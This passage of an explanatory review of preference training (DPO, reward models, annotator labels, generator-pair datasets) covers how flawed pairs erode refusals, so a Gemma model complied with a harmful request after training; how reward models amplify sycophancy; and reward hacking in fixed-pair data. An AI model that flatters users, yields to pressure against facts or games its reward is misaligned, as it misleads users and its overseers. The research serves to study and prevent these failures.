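The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner. They then trained each model on its pairs with DPO.

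On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on new prompts were similar. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so the drop was not a trade-off for making the models more helpful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports one case in which Gemma at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training.

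In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The cancellation argument explains why such pairs fail to teach refusal, which both answers share, but not why refusals became rarer. That happens only if the model shifts probability from the chosen refusal to answers outside the pair, as it did from "No" to "Yes". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. Breaking ties at random made little difference, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop.

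Developers often monitor preference training by checking how often the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* points out that a high score on this measure does not establish that the model writes better answers. A developer who relied on it could miss a collapse in refusals, because the measure covers only the answers in the pairs.

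### Filtering out pairs that are too similar

To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from their theory, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

> CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H(y) is the sum of the model's hidden states while it processes answer y. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, whether or not they share many words.

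The CHES score was tested on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by training on groups of 512 pairs, with the similarity between chosen and rejected answers varying by group. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict this loss.

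For the refusal data, the researchers adjusted the score for length, because pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high. They then ran DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which increased refusals. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised refusals less. Training on a separate, human-labelled set of answers from many models avoided the problem too, although the answers in those pairs also differ in other ways because different models wrote them.

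The filter has to discard most of the data. Results were similar when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. It mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers, so for this task a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. A score based on hidden states should be more useful where answers don't fall into two obvious types, but in those cases it is also harder to tell whether displacement does any harm. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there.

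Displacement may occur even when the chosen answers are clearly better than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from Qwen models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The trained model got worse, and both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. They suspect that training suppressed good behaviour because the rejected answers were so much better than the model's own, but they did not test this.

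### Why the rejected answer dominates the loss

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute displacement partly to the loss itself. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Doubling the chosen answer's probability to 0.8 improves the loss as much as halving the rejected answer's to 0.05, but the doubling takes a change of 0.4 and the halving only 0.05. The chosen answer's probability can also grow at most 2.5-fold, to 1, whereas the rejected answer's can shrink by any factor. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss does too, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer.

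In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, and the probability of the rejected ones fell faster. That many passes is unusual, so the experiment shows where the loss leads if training continues rather than what happens in a typical run.

Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer also changes the probabilities of its alternatives. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the log probability of the last one. This is the reverse of an SFT update, so the other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. After a step of size 1, the first token's probability rises to 80%, while the second's falls to 14% even though training didn't target it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) discusses this *squeezing effect*,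 which Ren and Sutherland identified, and proposes weakening the push on rejected answers depending on how likely they currently are.

Two earlier fixes act directly to keep the chosen answer likely. One adds an SFT term to the loss. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings, this term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and in their test the model moved far from the reference model. The other, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Its loss can still approach the minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero while the chosen answer's probability stays at its reference value.

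Their own repair, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

> π_mix(rejected) = λ × π(rejected) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(rejected)
>
> bounded loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π_mix(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

The developer picks λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. At λ = 0.5, the second fraction cannot fall below one half, even if the model stops writing the rejected answer. From then on, the loss can fall only if the chosen answer becomes more likely.

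The mixture also limits displacement. Both fractions start at 1, and the second never falls below 1 − λ. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the first fraction must stay at least as large as the second, so the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability. The proof covers only a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss could fall even if the chosen answer's probability drops sharply on some of them.

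A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 27.15 on an instruction-following test when trained with bounded DPO, compared with 26.46 for DPO-Positive and 25.25 for DPO. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 74.28 for bounded DPO and 72.73 for DPO. The smaller model also solved more school maths problems with bounded DPO (29.95%) than with DPO (27.45%). Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They did not test refusals.

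The bound also does not control which responses gain the lost probability. If "No" starts at 85% and λ is 0.5, it cannot fall below 42.5%, but "Yes" could still get most of the rest.

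## What annotators compare and what their labels leave out

DPO and reward models take the labels in a preference dataset as given. Those labels come from people or AI judges who saw two particular answers, followed particular instructions and chose from a fixed set of options. Any of these three constraints can keep a fault in an answer from being recorded.

### One comparison from start to finish

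*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons. Its researchers took prompts that people had sent to chatbots and had two of 17 language models answer each one. They filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so the pairs contain few dangerous answers that a model could learn to avoid.

Three to five annotators then compared the two answers and could judge only those answers. If both models had generated the answer that ibuprofen is fine for the warfarin patient, no annotator could have picked a correct warning against it.

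Annotators were given instructions on which differences should count. For example, they had to penalise answers in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments. Each annotator chose one of six verdicts, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, or a seventh, "Neither response is valid", and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could not record a tie. Annotators from one labelling company mostly recorded strong preferences, while those from another tended towards slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their workers differently or that the prompts differed in difficulty.

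More information disappeared after the labelling. Wang and colleagues removed every comparison that any annotator had marked "neither". For each remaining comparison, they averaged the three verdicts that agreed most, or dropped the comparison if even those three differed widely. Comparisons that averaged to a tie stayed in the published data, but the reward model did not train on them. The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won, so it leaves out the written reasons too.

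Without a "neither" option, annotators must choose one of two answers even when both are harmful. Suppose one answer tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen and the other tells them to take a double dose. The annotator picks the first, and the dataset labels it "chosen", as it would a good answer.

### Where the losing answers come from

Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, HH-RLHF, contains about 160,000 training pairs. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) write in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that its crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The answers came from a few models that Wang and colleagues call relatively weak by 2025 standards. Each published pair has a chosen and a rejected answer, but no label to show that the two answers tied or shared a fault.

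GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback in place of human annotators. Developers then pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one, as Lambert describes. A poor answer therefore becomes "chosen" if the others were even worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that a scoring bug in this dataset went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

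Users of the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, usually from different models. They can also vote for a tie or mark both as bad.

| Dataset | Who decides | Where the losing answer comes from | Tie possible? | "Both bad" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | A few relatively weak models | Not in the published pairs | Not in the published pairs |
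| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | A random lower-rated answer | Equal ratings, which cannot form a pair | Low ratings, which the pairing discards |
| Chatbot Arena | Users, on their own prompts | Usually a different model from the winner | Yes | Yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators, some of them specialists | The other of two models | Only after averaging | Yes, but the developers remove these |

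### When other options change the choice

The Bradley-Terry model and its extension to longer lists assume *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. The near-identical paths around an obstacle violate this assumption, and so do paraphrases, which exist in large numbers for almost any text.

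*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can reverse a reward model's ranking. The experiments used prompts such as "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. When each comparison had one answer from each model and most annotators preferred GPT-4's, the reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each comparison had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even though most annotators still preferred GPT-4's.

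For example, suppose 70% of annotators want detail and pick at random among the three detailed answers, while the other 30% pick the brief one. Each detailed answer then wins 23.3% of the time, and the brief one wins 30%. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore scores the brief answer highest. It predicts that the brief answer would beat a single detailed one 56% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

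Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs, where there is no third option to affect the choice. But single scores also cannot represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges for this kind of inconsistency. On UltraFeedback, judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a large one.

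Options that people would never pick can still affect their choices. In the *decoy effect*, which *Instructed to Bias* (2023) traces to a 1982 marketing experiment, the experimenter adds a third option that is worse in every respect than one of the original two, but not the other. People then become more likely to choose the option that clearly beats the decoy. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) reports that crowdworkers who labelled documents for relevance to a search rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when a clearly worse one was on the same screen. A mediocre chatbot answer may likewise look good beside a terrible one, although that experiment did not test chatbot answers.

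The other options on offer also affect AI judges' choices. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and had the models rank them again. The order of the two remaining answers reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the replaced answer stood in the list. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI model that picks an option from a list. Adding an option changed Jev's top choice for 5–6% of items, and for 15% when the new option was a near-copy of an existing one. The added option made Jev less likely to pick the option it resembled, which is the opposite of the decoy effect, so a single correction is unlikely to fix both.

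### Comparing answers and rating them

The same annotators' labels can favor different answers depending on whether the annotators rate answers one at a time or compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, direct comparisons of the same answers. The two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases, both for people and for GPT-3.5. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The winner was reversed in 14% of the human cases and 9% of GPT-3.5's, which is more than a third of the cases where both formats gave a winner. The human part covered only 500 comparisons, and people agreed with each other on just 63% of direct comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between annotators probably explains some of the reversals.

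For AI judges, direct comparison seems to magnify small differences. Tripathi and colleagues made the losing answer in a pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the edited answer in 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they rated each answer separately. When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, judges called a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons, but gave equal ratings at least 85% of the time when they rated the answers separately.

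Ratings can capture differences in quality. When Tripathi and colleagues made an answer that broke the instructions sound more assertive, judges using ratings still identified the better answer about as often as before, while judges making direct comparisons became much less accurate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges chose winners between answers whose ratings differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10 on average, and often chose differently when asked again.

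People change their minds too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

### What the winning answers have in common

Length and formatting are candidates for spurious features in human labels. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures thirteen features of responses in Arena votes, including length, lists, headers, bold text, emoji and hedging, and uses the prompt to predict how the winning and losing responses will differ on these features.

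The evidence on length is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no notable difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped every answer at 128 tokens. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found a weak correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. Wu also trained reward models after swapping half of the labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn about preferences. These models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Some of the bias towards longer answers may therefore come from the reward model or its training rather than from the annotators.

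Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, had ten language models predict the HH-RLHF labels, then gave them four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored below 0.74 without these measurements and up to 0.84 with them. The features helped together, but each had only a weak effect alone, so balancing a dataset for length would probably leave other shortcuts in place.

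Agreement with the user has attracted the most concern. *Sycophancy* means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the question in 2026 by separating cases where agreement is right from cases where it is wrong. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer validated the user, and it matched human majority labels about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating. Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

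| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| True claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement thus appears where the user is right. This weakens the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery, though the 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Arena is hard to explain this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Valid claims alone provide no training signal to distinguish "agree with the user" from "agree when the user is right".

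### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in the labels could reach the trained model. Suppose the patient writes, "I'm sure ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." Each possible answer either agrees or corrects the mistake. A pair of two agreeing answers cannot teach the reward model to favour agreement over correction, because what both answers share cancels out. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can do that. Shapira and colleagues summarise them in one number:

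> mixed-pair bias = average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over all mixed pairs

P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two answers' scores. So if the model fits the annotators' preferences, the bias equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers.

This bias can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because a few excellent corrections in the data can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, suppose annotators compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections with a probability of 60%, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer the agreeing answer to it with a probability of only 1%. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time on average, yet the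 bias is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise these scores. Suppose the model agrees with the patient 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. With a penalty β of 1 for drifting from the original model, the optimal model agrees 54% of the time. With β at 0.5, it agrees 76% of the time. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise that to just 2.7%. A model that already corrects the patient almost every time therefore has little sycophancy to amplify. When scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, rare agreeing answers with extremely high scores can also dominate under strong optimisation, even if corrections score higher on average.

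To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

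These tests support the link from reward to behaviour. They do not establish where the reward models got their bias, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure the annotators' preferences. They explain the link from those preferences to the bias with a theorem that assumes unlimited data.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts may share the mistake in the prompt, and so prefer an answer that repeats it. Arena's users label answers to their own prompts, and Arena had by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this is only weak evidence. As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and they did not test the penalty in training.

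### What else annotators could record

Ratings of single answers would show when both answers in a pair are bad, and experiments by Tripathi and colleagues suggest that such ratings also make AI judges harder to distract. But the results can depend on which annotators are included. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from datasets of human ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

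Ratings also don't clearly train better models than comparisons do. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the ratings-trained model raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about equal, at 4 and 5 points. Each training format did relatively better when the evaluation used the same format.

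Asking annotators for their reasons may recover some of what a label omits. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that written feedback worked better than comparisons for training models to summarise, though it takes about three times as long to give. But people may not know their reasons. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly swapped in the answer they had *not* chosen, and in 91% of these they did not point out the swap. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for "specific and accurate information". Some people noticed without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Their explanations of untampered choices may also be more accurate, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence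 of what decided the choice.

With separate labels for each criterion, annotators would not have to combine everything into one verdict. Separate labels would also help when annotators interpret a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question would not reveal this misunderstanding, because each annotator can be consistent. In the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, AI judges that assessed only instruction-following had fewer cycles and reversals than judges of overall quality, but the improvement was small. For example, the larger judge's reversals fell from 13.5% to 11.0% when the replaced answer came first in the list. Judges also don't always stick to the criterion they are given. The judges that favoured assertive answers had been told to assess only the formatting.

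The most direct way to handle a pair of bad answers is to let annotators choose "neither". There is some reason to expect them to use this option, because Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results shift dramatically when people can reply "I don't know". So far, developers have mostly used such verdicts to clean the data. Wang and colleagues deleted every comparison marked "neither", and Bansal and colleagues dropped all ties before training. A loss that requires a winner cannot use a "neither" verdict. Deleting a pair of harmful answers keeps the less harmful one from becoming a positive example, but it also discards two answers that a person has identified as bad.

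## When chosen and rejected answers come from different models

A developer can also build preference pairs without asking anyone to compare answers. A strong language model and a weak one answer the same prompts, and the developer always labels the strong model's answer as chosen. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes using this method for part of a small open model's preference data. Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) wrote the chosen answers, and Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion) wrote the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same two models. The method costs little, and the strong model's answer is usually better.

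When the chosen answers come from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, the label reflects which model wrote an answer as well as how good it is. Suppose the strong model likes bullet points and the weak one writes paragraphs. If only the strong model warns the warfarin patient, the pair rewards both the warning and the bullet points, and most other pairs reward bullet points too. In the formula for DPO's target model, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities becomes the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's, so DPO rewards whatever the strong model is more likely to write than the weak one.

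### How recognisable a model's writing is

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer. With five well-known chatbots, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, and developers often use two models from one family to produce the chosen and rejected answers. For two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, accuracy was still between 63% and 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

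A classifier could still usually tell which model wrote an answer after Sun and colleagues restricted length or formatting. With four open models, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they asked the models for a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Shuffling the words in each answer also made little difference, so much of the evidence is in word choice. Accuracy dropped close to chance only when one model wrote all the answers, with the classifier scoring between 50% and 60% at telling apart two ways of sampling from the same Llama model.

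### Guessing the label from one feature

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) derives how accurately a single feature can identify the chosen answer. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points, p_chosen is the share of chosen answers that have it and p_rejected is the share of rejected answers that do. If p_chosen is larger, someone who can see only this feature should guess that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both answers have them or neither does.

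Call the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature A, and the share in which only the rejected one has it B. The guesser is right in all of the first group, in none of the second, and in half of the rest:

> accuracy = A + 1/2 × (1 − A − B) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (A − B)

Pairs in which both answers have the feature add equally to p_chosen and p_rejected, so A − B is simply p_chosen − p_rejected. If the feature is more common among rejected answers, the guesser reverses the rule. In general,

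> accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

For example, let the strong model use bullet points in 90% of its answers and the weak one in 30%, independently of each other.

| Which answer has bullet points | Share of pairs | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 63% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | 0% |
| Both or neither | 27% + 7% = 34% | 17% |

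The guesser is right 80% of the time, which matches the formula's result, 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.8. Curci and colleagues assume that the two generators write independently, but the derivation above holds without that assumption.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the differences between the models stay the same. Several habits together are also a more reliable sign of which model wrote an answer than any one alone. If three independent habits each predict the model with 80% accuracy, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time.

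An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the strong model bolds the final result in 80% of maths answers and 20% of coding answers, and the weak model does the reverse. If the dataset is half maths and half coding, both models use bold 50% of the time, so the formula gives 50% and the feature looks harmless. But a language model gets the prompt as input, so it can learn a separate rule for each subject, and within each subject the accuracy is 80%.

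### A fixed pair against a judged pool

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from a fixed pair of models, always treating the larger model's answer as chosen. They then ran DPO on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the original dataset was designed. Before DPO, it averaged 38.75 on four benchmarks.

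| Source of the answers | Chosen answer longer | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% of pairs | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 48% | −0.88 |

Training on the five fixed pairs changed the average score by a mean of −0.14 points, compared with +4.80 for the original data. The original data also worked better than the pair of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B on all six other models in the study, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three of those models got worse on average after training on that pair.

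Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo2 pairs had almost no length bias and still did badly. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at style, recording eleven features of the generators' solutions to school maths problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones by these features alone. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It was 83% for one of the OLMo2 pairs and 100% for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

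The language models also learned to rank the fixed-pair data more accurately than the judged data, by a margin of about 27%, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues see this as a sign of *reward hacking*, meaning that training improved the reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure. That seems plausible, but two generators of very different quality would also produce pairs that are easy to rank, even without reward hacking. The original dataset differs from the fixed pairs in its answers, its judge and its number of generators, so the comparison shows that the fixed-pair recipe did worse, but not exactly why.

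### More generators without a judge

A better test of the explanation changes only the generators. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on maths, coding and instruction-following. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random and one model from each. They labelled the answer from the higher tier as chosen, without having a judge look at the answers.

| Model trained | Fixed pairs, average change | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators with a judge |
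|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators improved three of the four models but closed well under half of the gap with the judged data. Most of the gain was in instruction-following. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points there but lost 3.1 on school maths.

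The tier design may explain why the fix only partly worked. Models in the top tier always wrote chosen answers, and models in the bottom tier always wrote rejected ones. Only the three models in the middle appeared on both sides. Anyone who recognised which models wrote the two answers in a pair could still work out every label, although that is harder with nine models than with two.

### Safety training on another model's answers

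In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a common variant in which the model being trained writes the rejected answers. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and made preference data in seven ways. Every method used the same 10,000 prompts for safety training. They then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

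| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe, range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 0.16 | 0.01–0.29 |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 0.26 | 0.03–0.45 |
| Original human-labelled pair | Original human-labelled pair | 0.27 | 0.04–0.41 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 0.30 | 0.04–0.39 |
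| A larger open model's | The model's own | 0.50 | 0.33–0.69 |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 0.56 | 0.30–0.66 |
| The human-preferred answer in the dataset | The model's own | 0.64 | 0.31–0.69 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Self-generated pairs produced the lowest rate for all six models, and the three methods that paired an outside answer with the model's own produced the highest rates.

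This did not show up on standard benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues made general-purpose data in the same seven ways, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five benchmarks stayed between 0.56 and 0.58.

When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated chosen from rejected answers with hardly any overlap. The loss fell slowly and the two groups overlapped when the model being trained had generated both answers. Across all the datasets, the safest models were trained on data that was moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar answers may not differ enough in safety for a model to learn anything from them.

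They also tried to find the shortcut. They took the pairs that set human-preferred answers against the model's own, which led to an unsafe rate of 0.51, and removed one difference at a time:

- Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers changed the rate to 0.49.
- Deleting stray formatting, such as list symbols and speaker labels, changed it to 0.60.
- Keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt changed it to 0.53.

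None of these controls solved the problem. That fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a classifier can still identify which model wrote a text when length or formatting is equalised. But Wang and colleagues did not run the controls on the GPT-4o pairs, so the shortcut there could be simpler.

The advantage of self-generated pairs over the large pool is less certain than it looks in the table. Each rate comes from 100 replies, so 0.26 and 0.30 are practically the same. On a second measure, which counts replies without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, the pool of eleven models did at least as well as self-generated pairs for all six models. That measure is crude, because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4o's answers did damage, although that method also lacked the reward model that the self-generated method used to check which answer is safer.

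### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Someone reading through a dataset might notice a trait such as the use of bullet points, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a fixed pair of generators can also pass on a trait that is not visible in the answers.

In Blank and colleagues' test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question correctly. The user then objects, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. If the model switches to a wrong answer, they count the switch as *sycophantic agreement*. They used 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly at first.

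When the user raised one of 11 objections that named no other answer, OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data, gave in 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO, and about 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so DPO mainly changed how it responded to vaguer pressure.

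Nearly half of the DPO data came from the fixed pair of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each part separately. The rate was 21% with the judged data and 35% with the fixed-pair data (38% in the paper's detailed results).

They then swapped the labels, so that the answers from Qwen3-0.6B became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6%, far below where it had started. The prompts and answers were the same, so the effect depends on which model's answers are labelled as chosen. Swapping the labels is not a solution, though, because the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

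The result also held for a second model, Tülu-3-8B. Its developers had used a judged pool, and its rate had fallen from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

### The difference between the generators

Qwen3-32B gives in only 13.6% of the time, but that is more than 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO trains a model on the difference between the generators, so the model trained on Qwen3-32B's answers became far more sycophantic than either of them. This resembles the experiment in which preferring three headings to two led to 81 headings.

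Blank and colleagues therefore predicted that the trained model's rate would depend on the ratio of the two generators' rates. They trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of generators within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The logarithm of the ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results (R² = 0.76). The table shows four of the pairs, each trained in both directions. The starting model's rate was 12.5%.

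| Chosen generator (its own rate) | Rejected generator (its own rate) | Trained model's rate | With labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% | 5.1% |
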